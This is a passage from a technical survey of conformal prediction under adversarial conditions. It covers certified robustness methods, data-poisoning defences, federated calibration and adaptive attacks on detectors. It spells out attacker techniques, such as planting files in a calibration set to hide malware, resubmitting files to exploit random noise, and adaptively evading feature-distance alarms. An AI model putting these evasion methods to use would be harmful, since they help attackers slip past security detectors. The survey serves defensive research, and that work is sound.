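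The user only has to calibrate at a higher level, chosen so that c lowers it to the desired coverage. For 90% coverage under attack with ε/σ = 0.5, this level is about 96.3%. The method needs no sampling correction because it estimates nothing by sampling.

Using one copy of each input takes much less computation. Zargarbashi and colleagues first removed noise from ImageNet photos with an image-generating model, then classified them with a vision transformer, a newer and larger network than the residual ones. They estimate that processing 1,000 photos on one H100 processor takes 33 seconds with one copy of each photo and 71 minutes with 128. With the same classifier, the sets from one copy were about as large as BinCP's from 64 to 128 copies. They don't claim to beat BinCP when computing time is unlimited.

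In return, the one-sample method gives a weaker guarantee. CAS and BinCP ensure, apart from a small allowance for sampling error, that an input covered before the attack stays covered after it. The one-sample method guarantees coverage only on average over its own noise, and Zargarbashi and colleagues state that an attacker can break the guarantee if the noise is fixed. A scanner must therefore draw the noise after the file arrives, from a source the attacker cannot predict. An attacker who can submit the same file repeatedly can still exploit fresh noise. If each draw has a 10% chance of dropping the label "malware", 20 submissions have an 88% chance of producing at least one set without it. The sets for a given input also vary more from run to run than BinCP's do.

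### Verification and Lipschitz-bounded networks

Smoothing treats the model as a black box. A defender who has the network's weights can instead compute bounds on how far its output can move. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) does this with neural network verification, which tracks the whole range of permitted inputs through the network layer by layer to bound the output. The paper's method, VRCP, uses these bounds in the shared argument, either at test time or during calibration. It adds no random noise and has no sampling error. It supports the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms and also works for numerical predictions.

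Exact limits take too long to compute except for small networks. Jeary and colleagues therefore used faster algorithms whose limits are valid but looser than necessary. They expect these limits to be too loose to be useful for large networks.

The experiments compared VRCP with RSCP+ on the same networks, under the same ℓ2 attack and with a coverage target of 90%. The attack used an ε of 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and 0.02 for the other two data sets, and RSCP+ used 1,024 noisy copies. Each cell in the table gives the average number of labels in a set and the coverage under attack.

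| Method | CIFAR-10 (10 labels) | CIFAR-100 (100 labels) | TinyImageNet (200 labels) | Seconds per image, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split conformal | 1.7 / 87.8% | 6.7 / 89.0% | 38.2 / 88.6% | not reported |
| RSCP+ | 10 / 100% | 100 / 100% | 200 / 100% | 0.09, 0.09, 0.24 |
| RSCP+ with transformed scores | 8.4 / 98.3% | 26.4 / 92.5% | 90.6 / 93.1% | 0.09, 0.09, 0.24 |
| VRCP at test time | 4.5 / 98.6% | 22.5 / 97.1% | 72.5 / 95.8% | 0.5, 7.2, 0.2 |
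| VRCP during calibration | 5.0 / 99.5% | 23.7 / 98.3% | 77.8 / 96.5% | the same, for calibration images only |

VRCP has the smallest robust sets in every column, but its lead is clear only on CIFAR-10. Set sizes for RSCP+ with transformed scores varied so much between random splits that their 95% intervals, 26.4 ± 9.7 and 90.6 ± 20.1, include VRCP's averages. Jeary and colleagues also set the noise to twice ε, which is very weak when ε is this small, so RSCP+ needed the same correction of 0.5 as in the example with ε = 0.125.

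The attack reduced the coverage of ordinary sets by only one or two percentage points, while robust sets on CIFAR-10 were at least two and a half times as large as the ordinary ones. A stronger attack within the same limit might have reduced coverage further, but at this value of ε most of the extra labels in the robust sets guard against alterations that nobody has found.

Another way to avoid sampling is to build the network so that its output cannot change quickly. A network has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by ε never moves the output by more than Lε. Massena and colleagues used networks built this way for robust conformal prediction in 2025. If the constant is known, bounding the score takes one multiplication, and the network runs once per input. However, the defender cannot use this method on an existing classifier unless a useful constant is known for it. According to Zargarbashi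 and colleagues, both this method and VRCP work with limits of around 0.02, compared with 0.25 for smoothing.

Zargarbashi and colleagues compared their one-sample method with both at these small limits on CIFAR-10 and got smaller prediction sets. They used a vision transformer, so part of the advantage may come from the better classifier. A security team would have the same advantage, because smoothing works with any classifier.

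### Covering most alterations instead of all

Ghosh and colleagues weaken the guarantee in another way. Their probabilistically robust sets contain the true label with probability at least 1−α when the alteration is drawn at random from a distribution the user chooses, but this guarantee may fail for the worst alteration.

The method takes a quantile of quantiles. For each calibration example, it draws many random alterations and finds a score that nearly all of them fall below. It then sets the threshold high enough to cover most of these scores. For a 90% guarantee, the user could cover 94.7% of the alterations for 95% of the examples, since 0.947 × 0.95 is about 0.90. The proof assumes that the exact quantiles are known, so the guarantee is only approximate with a finite number of examples and alterations.

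On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the resulting sets had on average about 20 fewer labels than RSCP's. With one of the two scores tested, RSCP's sets averaged about 30 labels on CIFAR-100 and about 60 on ImageNet. The comparison used RSCP without the sampling correction, so RSCP's sets were smaller than a valid certificate would have allowed.

This guarantee suits accidental changes, such as sensor noise or recompressed photos. It suits evasion poorly, because an attacker searches for the few alterations that the set doesn't cover. Ghosh and colleagues also tested a version designed for worst-case attacks. Its coverage came within about two percentage points of the 90% target, but only against the attacks they ran.

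### Attacks that ignore the limit

The main objection to all these guarantees is that real attackers do not have to keep their changes within a norm limit. A limit on the ℓ2 norm makes sense for photos because a small enough change is invisible and leaves the true label the same. But a malware author only needs the program to keep working, and can add megabytes of unused code without affecting that.

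Raising ε to allow for larger changes does not help. Suppose a classifier describes a program by thousands of yes-or-no features, one for each system function the program might call. An attacker who adds 100 harmless calls changes 100 features from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 distance of √100 = 10. With σ = 0.25, ε/σ is 40, and the robust threshold is so close to 1 that practically every label stays in the set. Bringing ε/σ down to 0.5 would require noise with a standard deviation of 20, which is 20 times the difference between a feature's two possible values.

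One reply is that the shared argument works for any set of permitted alterations, not just those limited by a norm, as long as the defender can bound the score over all of them. CAS has a version for binary features, with separate limits on how many the attacker may add and remove. It flips features at random instead of adding Gaussian noise, and it flips zeros and ones at different rates because most features are usually zero. The defender has to swap the two limits because it works backwards from the altered input. If the attacker may add up to five calls to a program and remove none, the original has up to five fewer calls than the program the defender receives.

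This version fits malware much better, but the defender still has to choose how many added calls to allow for. If she allows for five, the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who adds six. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested this version on a citation network, and the other methods in this section were tested on images or simulated games, so there is no evidence yet on how large the prediction sets would be for malware.

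Instead of relying on one limit on attack size, a defender can also use the one-sample bound to calculate the minimum coverage that remains at each size. A method calibrated at 90% with no allowance for attacks keeps at least 78% coverage at ε/σ = 0.5, 61% at 1 and 24% at 2. Actual coverage may be much higher, because the bound assumes the worst possible score function. Both 2025 papers report that smoothed sets with no allowance for attacks lost coverage more slowly than ordinary ones in tests on attacked images. That result depends on the attacks used. A bound expressed in ε also gives no guarantee for changes whose size the norm does not capture.

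## Proofs for poisoned or contaminated data

The methods that are robust to altered test inputs assume that the calibration data are clean. An attacker who can tamper with those data can move the threshold instead of disguising his malware.

### What a few altered scores can do

The threshold is one score from the sorted list of calibration scores. With n = 99 calibration examples and α = 0.1, it is the 90th smallest score, and coverage averages 90%. Suppose an attacker lowers five scores from above the threshold to zero. The old 85th smallest score becomes the threshold, and average coverage falls to 85%. If the attacker instead raises five scores from below the threshold to the top of the list, the old 95th becomes the threshold and the prediction sets grow.

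| What the attacker does | New threshold, by its rank among the 99 clean scores | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90th | 90% |
| Lowers five scores | 85th | 85% |
| Raises five scores | 95th | 95% |
| Adds five examples with low scores | 90th | 90% |
| Adds five examples with high scores | 95th | 95% |
| Raises ten scores | a score he chose | up to 100% |

In the last row, only 89 untouched scores remain, so the 90th smallest is one of the attacker's. He can set it so high that every prediction set contains every label.

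Adding examples with low scores does little harm, because the larger calibration set also raises the rank of the threshold. An attacker who can only add examples can therefore hide attacks but can hardly cause false alarms.

If the false-alarm rate is set low, an attacker can hide malware by planting very few files in the calibration set. For example, the company with 999 clean files raises an alarm when a p-value is at most 0.01. If an attacker plants ten files that score higher than his malware, the malware's p-value is at least 11/1,010, which is above 0.01, so it raises no alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, one planted file is enough. An attacker can plant these files if the company regularly adds recent unflagged files to its calibration set.

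A defender who expects at most five altered scores could use the 95th smallest score as the threshold instead of the 90th. Coverage then stays at 90% or more however the attacker alters them. But the attacker now needs to raise only five scores instead of ten to control the threshold.

*Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first poisoning attacks aimed at conformal prediction. The attacker has no access to the model's internals and tries to change how uncertain the model appears on chosen examples, rather than make it misclassify them. Li and colleagues report that their attacks changed this uncertainty more effectively than ordinary poisoning did, and that existing defences against ordinary poisoning did not stop them.

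### Partition and vote

Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, define two kinds of reliability for prediction sets against an attacker who can insert, delete or relabel a limited number of examples. A set is coverage reliable if the attacker cannot remove any label from it, and size reliable if the attacker cannot add one. Changing an example's features counts as one deletion and one insertion, however large the change.

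Their method splits the data so that each poisoned example can affect only a small part of the result.

1. Divide the training data into parts, using a number computed from each example's content, such as the sum of an image's pixel values. If the split depended on the order of the examples, one insertion could shift all the later ones into different parts.
2. Train a separate classifier on each part, with no randomness that could change from one run to the next.
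3. Score a label by the share of classifiers that vote for it. Fewer votes make the label more unusual.
4. Divide the calibration data into parts in the same way. Each part gives its own threshold, and so its own prediction set for a new input.
5. Keep the labels that appear in enough of these sets.

The required number of sets comes from the binomial distribution. With 22 calibration parts and α = 0.1, a label must appear in at least 18 of the 22 sets. If each set independently contained the true label with probability 90%, the true label would appear in fewer than 18 sets only 6% of the time. If 19 were required, it would appear in too few sets 17% of the time, which exceeds α.

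Inserting, deleting or relabelling one calibration example affects one part, so in the worst case it changes one vote. A label that appears in m sets is still kept after r examples are poisoned if m − r ≥ 18, so even a label that appears in all 22 sets is guaranteed to be kept only against at most four poisoned examples. A label that appears in m sets stays excluded if m + r ≤ 17, so one that appears in none stays excluded with up to 17 poisoned examples. Each part must also keep at least 1/α − 1 = 9 examples after any deletions, or its threshold becomes infinite. The 99 examples from the table could form nine parts of eleven, which would tolerate at most two poisoned examples.

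Training data need a further step because a poisoned training example can change the scores of both the new input and the calibration examples. With 100 classifiers, r poisoned training examples can change at most r votes on any input. The defender computes the worst score each calibration example could have had, then uses these scores to compute the strictest possible threshold. A label is safe if its worst score meets that threshold.

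Scholten and Günnemann tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 calibration images and a coverage target of 90%.

| Poisoned data | Parts | Coverage on clean data | Average set size | Poisoned examples | Sets that provably lose no label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 22 | 90.2% | 0.94 | 4 | over 93% |
| Training | 100 | 90.7% | 3.18 | 4 | over 34% |
| Both | 100 training, 40 calibration | 92% | 3.41 | 3 of each | over 31% |

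Splitting the calibration data does little harm here, and even with 15 poisoned calibration examples, over 87% of the sets provably gain no label. Splitting the training data does much more harm, because each classifier is trained on so few images. On CIFAR-100, classifiers trained on a tenth of the data were right about 30% of the time, compared with at least 70% for one trained on all of it. The average set contained more than 42 of the 100 labels. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet reduced that average to about 18, even with the training data split into 100 parts, but the guarantee then doesn't cover poisoning of the ImageNet data.

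The proof that the voted sets keep their coverage on clean data has a gap. Scholten and Günnemann treat the votes as independent because the calibration parts do not overlap, but all the votes concern the same new example. If its true label has an unusually high score, most parts exclude it. Suppose each of the 22 parts held only nine examples and no scores were tied. The true label would be in at least 18 sets only if its score were no higher than the fifth-lowest of the 22 thresholds, which happens about 84% of the time, not 90%. Parts in the experiment held about 45 examples each, and measured coverage met the target. The limits on what an attacker can add or remove don't depend on this argument, because they rely only on vote counts.

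*Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (2026) describes EnCP, a newer method of this type that defends against a bounded number of poisoned training or calibration examples.

### Certificates for altered features and labels

Zargarbashi and colleagues keep one model and one calibration set. Their defender works backwards from the data she has, as she does for altered test inputs, and considers every calibration set the attacker could have started from. She uses the highest threshold that any of these sets gives. The clean set is one of them, so her threshold is at least as high as the clean set's, and coverage stays at 1−α or more.

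Separate certificates cover changes to features and changes to labels. The first applies when the attacker alters the features of at most k calibration examples, each within a fixed limit such as an ℓ2 distance of 0.12. The defender needs the bounds from randomized smoothing to know how far each score could have moved. The second applies when the attacker changes the labels of at most k examples but not their features. The defender can then score each example with every possible label, so she needs neither smoothing nor a limit on distance. In both cases, a standard optimization program finds the highest threshold in a few minutes.

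On CIFAR-10, changing one calibration label lowered the coverage of ordinary sets from 89.7% to 87.2%, and changing two lowered it to 85.9%. The certified sets kept 90% coverage in both attacks, but their average size on clean data rose from 1.41 labels to 1.58 and 1.62, respectively. The exact figures call for some caution because Zargarbashi and colleagues describe calibration sets of 100 to 150 examples, where altering one score should lower coverage by at most about one percentage point on average, less than the 2.5 points reported.

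Prediction sets that protect against altered features were also small when the attacker could change only three images, averaging about 1.8 labels. When the attacker could change all the images, the average set had 3.2 labels at a distance of 0.12 and 7.3 at 0.25.

These certificates protect average coverage, while partition and vote protects individual sets. The certificates also don't account for inserted or deleted examples, and they don't limit how many labels an attacker can add to a set. This last gap is serious for an alarm because planted malware raises the threshold for the label "clean", so later malware gets that label too. Coverage of clean files does not fall, and a defender who raises the threshold further to protect it makes the malware even harder to detect.

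### Dishonest participants

Federated conformal prediction lets several companies calibrate a shared model without showing each other their files. Each company scores its own examples and sends a summary of the scores to a server, which computes a common threshold, but a dishonest company can send an arbitrary summary.

In *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction* (Kang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), each participant sends the server a histogram of its scores, and the server looks for histograms that do not fit with the rest. It measures the distance between every pair and rates each participant by its average distance to its nearest neighbours. If six of ten participants are honest, the server uses five neighbours, keeps the six participants with the lowest ratings and computes the threshold from their histograms. This excludes false histograms that are far from the honest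 ones, and those close to them can move the threshold only a little. The honest participants must be in the majority. If the server doesn't know how many are honest, it estimates the number from how tightly the histograms cluster.

In tests on CIFAR-10 with 40% dishonest participants and a 90% coverage target, an attack that made all the dishonest participants' examples look perfectly ordinary cut the undefended method's coverage to 82.9%. This is close to the expected 83%, because the dishonest scores fill the bottom 40% of the list and the threshold covers only 50 of the remaining 60 percentage points. The opposite attack, which made those examples look as unusual as possible, caused the undefended method to include all ten labels in every set. The defended method kept coverage at 89.7% and 89.2% under the two attacks, with about 2.3 labels per set.

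The proven bound on coverage is much weaker than these results. It holds with a confidence that the user chooses, and one of the losses it allows for is

(Hz / 2√n) × (1 + 2N / (n(1−τ))),

where H is the number of histogram bins, n is the size of the smallest honest calibration set, N is the total number of examples held by dishonest participants, τ is the ratio of dishonest to honest participants, and z is a normal quantile that depends on the confidence. Suppose six honest and four dishonest companies have 10,000 files each and use ten bins. At 90% confidence z is about 3.1, and the loss comes to more than 100 percentage points, so the bound guarantees nothing. With ten million files each, it is still about 12 points. Kang and colleagues report that their bounds were tight in a test on small photos in 200 classes, but a company would have to work out the bound for its own numbers before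 relying on it.

Later papers include *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026) and *Byzantine-Robust Federated RAG via Aligned Calibration and Fixed-Membership Conformal Prediction* (2026). The second deals with systems that retrieve documents for a language model.

### Accidental contamination

Even without an attacker, the "normal" examples used to calibrate an anomaly detector often include some unnoticed anomalies. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, show that this usually makes the detector too cautious. If the calibration set contains n₀ clean examples and n₁ anomalies, then

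false-alarm rate ≤ α − (n₁ / (n₀+1)) × (1 − α − F),

where F is the expected share of those anomalies that score at or below the threshold. A reasonably accurate detector gives most anomalies high scores, so F is small and the false-alarm rate falls below α.

For example, suppose five of the company's 999 "clean" files are malware and score above all the others. At α = 0.01, F is zero and the bound is about 0.5%, half the intended rate. The detector also loses power, because new malware must score above all but four of the truly clean files, instead of all but nine. If the five malware files all had low scores instead, F would be 1 and the bound would rise only to 1.005%.

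Power falls most when the share of anomalies is close to or above α. On the network with 100 attacks in a million events, a sample of 99,999 recorded events contains about ten attacks. If these have the highest scores, a detector set to a false-alarm rate of 0.01% never flags a new attack that scores below them.

Bashari and colleagues have people check the m examples with the highest scores and remove only the confirmed anomalies, because deleting the examples unchecked would also remove clean ones and lower the threshold too far. They prove that if m is at most α(n+1), the false-alarm rate exceeds α by at most 1/(n₀+1), apart from a term for the anomalies that remain. That term usually lowers the rate, for the same reason as before. For the 99,999 events, the condition allows ten checks, enough to find all ten attacks if they score highest.

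The table gives their averages over six image data sets, with a target of 1% and 50 checked examples. The middle columns show how many more anomalies the detector caught than it did with the contaminated set.

| Anomalies in the calibration set | False alarms, contaminated set | Gain in power, perfectly clean set | Gain in power, 50 checked | False alarms, top scores deleted unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
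| 1% | 0.8% | 17% | 17% | 1.7% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 55% | 52% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 96% | 79% | 3.6% |

Using the 50 checks instead to build a small clean calibration set caught nothing, because 50 examples cannot give a p-value as low as 0.01.

Checking labels helps less against a deliberate attacker, who can plant harmless programs that look like malware to the detector, such as installers compressed with the same tools as malware. An analyst will correctly label these programs clean and leave them in the calibration set, where they raise the threshold just as planted malware would.

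## Controlled attack experiments on images and network traffic

An attack experiment gives a maximum for worst-case coverage. If researchers find alterations within a set limit that reduce coverage to 60%, the worst case is at most 60%, apart from sampling error, and a better attack may reduce it further. A proof that covers every alteration within the same limit gives a minimum for coverage under attack.

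### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

Papernot and McDaniel used conformal prediction to detect evasion in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018). Each layer of a neural network represents an image as a new list of numbers. At every layer, their method finds the training images with the most similar lists. The nonconformity score of a label is the number of these neighbours with a different label. The method computes a p-value for each label, predicts the label with the highest one, and reports that p-value as the prediction's "credibility".

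An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model err. Papernot and McDaniel expected the neighbours of such an image to have conflicting labels, which would give it low credibility. They tested an attack designed against their defence, and it mostly failed. The attack altered an image until its first-layer representation was close to that of an image from another class.

The attack assumed that similarity at the first layer would carry over to later layers. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, dropped this assumption and moved the image towards training images of the wrong class at all layers together. Because the number of neighbours changes in jumps and gives no usable gradient, they replaced the count with a smooth approximation. They tested the attack on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 750 calibration images. With changes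 of up to 0.2 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, the new attack reduced accuracy from 98.8% to 17.4%, while the older attack reduced it to 88.9%.

Average credibility fell from 0.66 on clean images to 0.10 on attacked ones, so the p-values were somewhat useful for detecting attacks. But rejecting every image with a credibility below 0.1 lowered accuracy on clean images to about 91% and still let through 28% of the images from one version of the attack and 43% from another.

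The credibility score forced attackers to make larger changes. *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020) describes an attack on MNIST that continues until nearly all the neighbours belong to the wrong class. When at least 98% of them did, credibility was 0.275 or more and the average change had an ℓ2 norm of 3.4. Full credibility required an average change of 4.0. When Sitawarin and Wagner ignored credibility, they had needed an average change of only 2.2 to fool the method on every test image. Changes of 3.4 or more are clearly visible and start to make the digit look like one of the other class. However, according to the 2020 paper, a better attack might achieve high credibility with smaller changes. Earlier research also suggested that adversarial examples are even easier to find on other data, so MNIST favours the defender.

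### Calibrating on attacked images

A defender who expects an attack can run it on her calibration images. If the attacker uses the same procedure on the test images, the attacked calibration and test images are exchangeable, so the proof by ranks applies. The true labels of attacked images usually have higher scores, so the threshold rises.

Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks*, did this with a standard adversarial attack. It follows the model's gradient for 100 steps and may change each colour value by up to 8/255, about 3% of its range. On clean images, the prediction sets averaged 1.03 labels for CIFAR-10 and 2.39 for CIFAR-100. On attacked images, coverage stayed high, but the sets contained nearly all of the 10 or 100 labels. The attack had destroyed the classifier's ranking of the labels, and no threshold can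 restore it. RSCP, the smoothing method, did no better when Liu and colleagues raised its ε from 0.125 to 0.5.

These results don't show how far coverage falls when the threshold is calibrated on clean images. Ghosh and colleagues had tested that case with weaker attacks, and coverage fell below 80% for prediction sets designed to reach 90%.

The defender usually doesn't know how strong the attack will be. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, studied what happens when the attack strength used in calibration differs from the strength at test time. They found that coverage rises steadily with the calibration strength. For an attacker who always finds the worst permitted alteration, this happens because raising the limit on alterations can't lower any calibration score. The threshold therefore can't fall, and every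 prediction set grows or stays the same.

Qian and Xing also ask how wrong the defender's guess can be. Suppose she wants 90% coverage and accepts anything within a tolerance β of it. For small attacks, they find that the range of test strengths that keeps coverage within this band has length

β / (‖∇f‖ × g),

where ‖∇f‖ measures how fast the probability of the true label changes as the input moves, and g is the density of those probabilities at the threshold. For each unit of attack strength at test time, coverage changes by roughly twice the product of the two. If coverage falls by two percentage points for every extra 1/255 of strength, a band from 87% to 93% spans 3/255. A defender who calibrates at 4/255 then stays within the band for attacks between 2.5/255 and 5.5/255. Calibrating at a higher strength moves this range up without making it longer. To lengthen it, she needs a model that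 reacts less to small changes.

The result depends on the attack procedure as well as its strength. Qian and Xing used a single gradient step in their experiments. An attacker who takes 100 steps within the same limit can find worse alterations, so calibrating on single-step attacks does not guarantee coverage against multi-step ones. Qian and Xing also used the ℓ2 norm in their proofs but ℓ∞ in their experiments, explaining that ℓ2 attacks of comparable size hardly affected the models.

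### Training for smaller prediction sets

Since calibration cannot correct the ranking of the labels, the classifier has to withstand the attack. The usual method is adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked images. Liu and colleagues compared plain adversarial training with two refinements, TRADES and MART. They attacked the models with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, again with a limit of 8/255. Coverage ranged from 91.8% to 95.3%. Each cell in the table gives the average set size and the accuracy of the model's top label, both under attack.

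| Data set | Labels | Plain adversarial training | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2.54 / 47.8% | 2.49 / 50.5% | 3.07 / 48.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 14.3 / 24.9% | 12.2 / 26.3% | 15.3 / 27.4% |
| Caltech-256 | 256 | 23.7 / 43.4% | 22.8 / 43.7% | 28.9 / 44.6% |
| CUB-200 | 200 | 17.8 / 23.3% | 22.3 / 22.3% | 25.0 / 24.0% |

All three kinds of training give informative sets where an ordinary classifier gives almost none. Liu and colleagues conclude that the refinements often produce larger sets despite their better accuracy. In the table, this holds for MART on all four data sets, but TRADES has smaller sets than plain adversarial training on three of them.

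A more accurate classifier can need larger prediction sets, because accuracy depends only on how often the true label ranks first. Suppose one classifier ranks the true label first for half the images and second for the other half, while another ranks it first for 60% and twentieth for the rest. The second is more accurate but needs far larger sets to reach 90% coverage.

Liu and colleagues therefore changed the training to penalise the model for spreading its probability over many labels, and to weight each example by how highly the model ranks its true label. They report smaller prediction sets on all four datasets.

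Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, started from an attacker who wants to enlarge the prediction sets. In a security setting, such an attacker could swamp analysts with undecided cases. He doesn't need to know the defender's error level. He looks for the alteration that maximises

Σ σ((f_k − f_y) / T),

where f_y is the model's output for the true label, f_k its output for label k, and the sum runs over all labels. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and T controls how steeply. When T is small, the sum is roughly the number of wrong labels that the model rates above the true one. All of those labels enter any prediction set that contains the true label.

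The matching defence trains the classifier on images attacked in this way. It splits the training data in two, computes a threshold from one part, and uses the other to make the prediction sets at that threshold smaller. Bao and colleagues report that their attack produced larger sets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet than existing attacks did, and that their training made models more robust to both their attack and others. The training changes only the score, so coverage still requires calibration images that match the attacked test images.

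### Adaptive attacks on calibrated alarms

Borji (2026) showed in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* that an alarm can keep its false-alarm rate while losing all its detection power. His detector measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training classes, and he set its threshold to flag 5% of clean images it had not been fitted on. A conformal alarm at the same level would use almost the same threshold, but Borji doesn't present this as a conformal method.

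One unusual attack makes large, visible changes to an image without changing the model's correct answer. In a pilot, five people recognized 85% of clean CIFAR-10 images but only 8% of the most heavily altered ones. The model still classified all of the most heavily altered images correctly, with nearly full confidence. Detectors based on the model's confidence flagged none of these images, while the feature-distance detector flagged all of them, along with 98% of ordinary adversarial examples.

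Borji then adapted the attack to the detector by adding a small penalty for feature distance. Detection fell from 100% to 0%, while at least 99% of the attacks still succeeded and the changes remained just as large. A second detector, fitted on separate data, also flagged nothing, so the attacker did not need to know the exact detector.

The detector flags 5% of clean images, so a detection rate of 0% means that the attacked images look more ordinary than clean ones. A defender could also flag images that look too ordinary, but an attacker who knew this could make images that look about as ordinary as a typical clean image.

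The adaptive attack completely evaded a variant with separate statistics for each class when the variant's threshold came from held-out images. The variant had seemed to resist the attack when its threshold came from the same images as its statistics, but its real false-alarm rate was then 77%.

Newer detectors do better but still have limits. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a second network, the verifier, to check its answers. The training images fool the classifier and are also hard for the verifier. An image's suspicion score is higher when the verifier gives a lower probability to the classifier's answer. Each predicted class has its own threshold, set at the 95th percentile of the scores of clean calibration images. This resembles class-conditional calibration, but the paper claims no finite-sample guarantee. The measured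 false-alarm rates were between 5.1% and 5.6%.

They attacked each detector with full knowledge of its score and counted only images that had fooled the classifier. The table shows the share of these images that each detector caught at a 5% false-alarm rate. SVHN contains photos of house numbers, and STL-10 contains photos of animals and vehicles.

| Detector | Limit on the attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
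|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38.8% | 41.7% | 46.9% |
| Feature distance | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Classifier's confidence | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0.5% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| Verifier | ℓ2, 3.0 | 2.7% | 2.4% | 62.0% |

Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained the verifier only on ℓ∞ attacks. It performed about equally well on two ℓ∞ procedures that were not used in training, but on CIFAR-10 and SVHN it flagged ℓ2 attacks less often than clean images. When they removed the adaptive attacks from its training on CIFAR-10, the share of attacks it missed rose from 54% to nearly 100%.

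Even the better results would be far too weak for the example network, which has 100 attacks in a million events. If the rates carried over, the verifier would catch about 40 of the attacks and raise about 50,000 false alarms a day.

### Testing several inputs together

Inputs can also be tested in batches, since an attack that is hard to detect in one image may be easier to detect across 20. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of incoming images with a collection of clean ones. It then pools the images, splits them at random into two new groups many times, and raises an alarm if the original difference is larger than 95% of the differences between the random groups. This is a permutation test, so a clean batch triggers the alarm at most 5% of the time.

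The test combines two measures of difference, one comparing how widely the images' features spread and the other comparing how the features respond to added noise. The table shows detection power on CIFAR-10 for batches made up entirely of attacked images, with a perturbation limit of 4/255. In each adaptive case, the attacker targeted the measure named in that row.

| Measure | Batch of 10, ordinary attack | Batch of 10, adaptive attack | Batch of 50, adaptive attack |
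|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of features | 100% | 18.6% | 61.4% |
| Response to noise | 48.6% | 38.8% | 91.4% |
| Both combined | 100% | 81.8% | 100% |

Of the two measures, the one that works better against an ordinary attack is easier to evade. A test that combines them is much harder to evade, and with batches of 20 it already had 99.8% power against the adaptive attack.

Attacks are harder to detect in batches that also contain clean images. In batches of 50 under the ordinary attack, power was 90% when 40% of the images were attacked and 35% when 20% were. With one attack in 10,000 events, nearly every batch would be clean, and a single attacked input would have little effect on a batch's result. The test is suited to detecting an attacker who sends many altered inputs in a short time, for example to probe a detector. It also flags harmless changes in the data, because its null hypothesis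 is that the incoming images come from the same distribution as the clean ones.

### Intrusion detectors built on language models

The input to a network intrusion detector is often a table row describing a connection, with entries such as its duration and the number of packets in each direction. An attacker controls some of these entries directly, and such a row has no obvious equivalent of a small change to an image.

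In the single-author preprint *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, Li (2026) tested conformal prediction on tables of network connection features. The classifiers were language models with seven or eight billion parameters, fine-tuned to read a connection's features as text and assign one of five labels. The nonconformity score is one minus the probability the model gives a label. The attacks change rows of features rather than packets. After each change, a program adjusts related entries, for example by recomputing a rate from a count and a duration, but this does not ensure that anyone could send traffic with those values.

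In the main experiments, Li changed attacker-controlled features by random amounts within a limit. A threshold calibrated on clean traffic for 95% coverage failed on all three benchmarks. To fix this, Li proposes calibrating on traffic altered the way the attacker is expected to alter it.

The proof assumes that the original connections are independent draws from one distribution and that each one, including the new one, is altered by an independent draw from the same random procedure. The altered connections are then also independent draws from one distribution, so they are exchangeable, and the proof by ranks gives 95% coverage. The changes can be large, but the attacker must use the procedure that the defender calibrated on and make choices that don't depend on the connection.

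The table gives Li's results for one of the models, LLaMA3-8B, at the larger of two limits. The reweighted column shows the results after correcting for covariate shift with weights estimated from the data.

| Benchmark | Coverage, clean threshold | Coverage, reweighted | Coverage, calibrated on altered traffic | True label ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIKARI-2021 | 83.7% | 89.7% | 94.7% | 90.6% |
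| CIC-IDS-2018 | 36.1% | 35.3% | 96.8% | 30.2% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 8.0% | 50.9% | 94.2% | 14.3% |

Reweighting fails when clean and altered traffic barely overlap, because a few calibration examples then get nearly all the weight. On RT-IoT2022, coverage was 16%, 73% and 64% in three random samples.

Calibrating on altered traffic restores coverage on every benchmark, but the prediction sets are useful only on HIKARI-2021, where most contain a single label. On CIC-IDS-2018, they contain an average of 4.5 of the five labels. On altered RT-IoT2022 traffic, the model ranks the true label first less often than random guessing would. Two other language models and a conventional classifier based on decision trees showed the same pattern, so Li attributes it to the altered data rather than to a particular model.

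With a single threshold, coverage was also much lower for some rare attacks than on average, falling to 48% for one class of attack in HIKARI-2021 and 60% for one in CIC-IDS-2018. Calibrating each class separately on altered traffic raised the lowest coverage for any class to 98% in HIKARI-2021 and 94% in CIC-IDS-2018.

### A stronger attacker on network traffic

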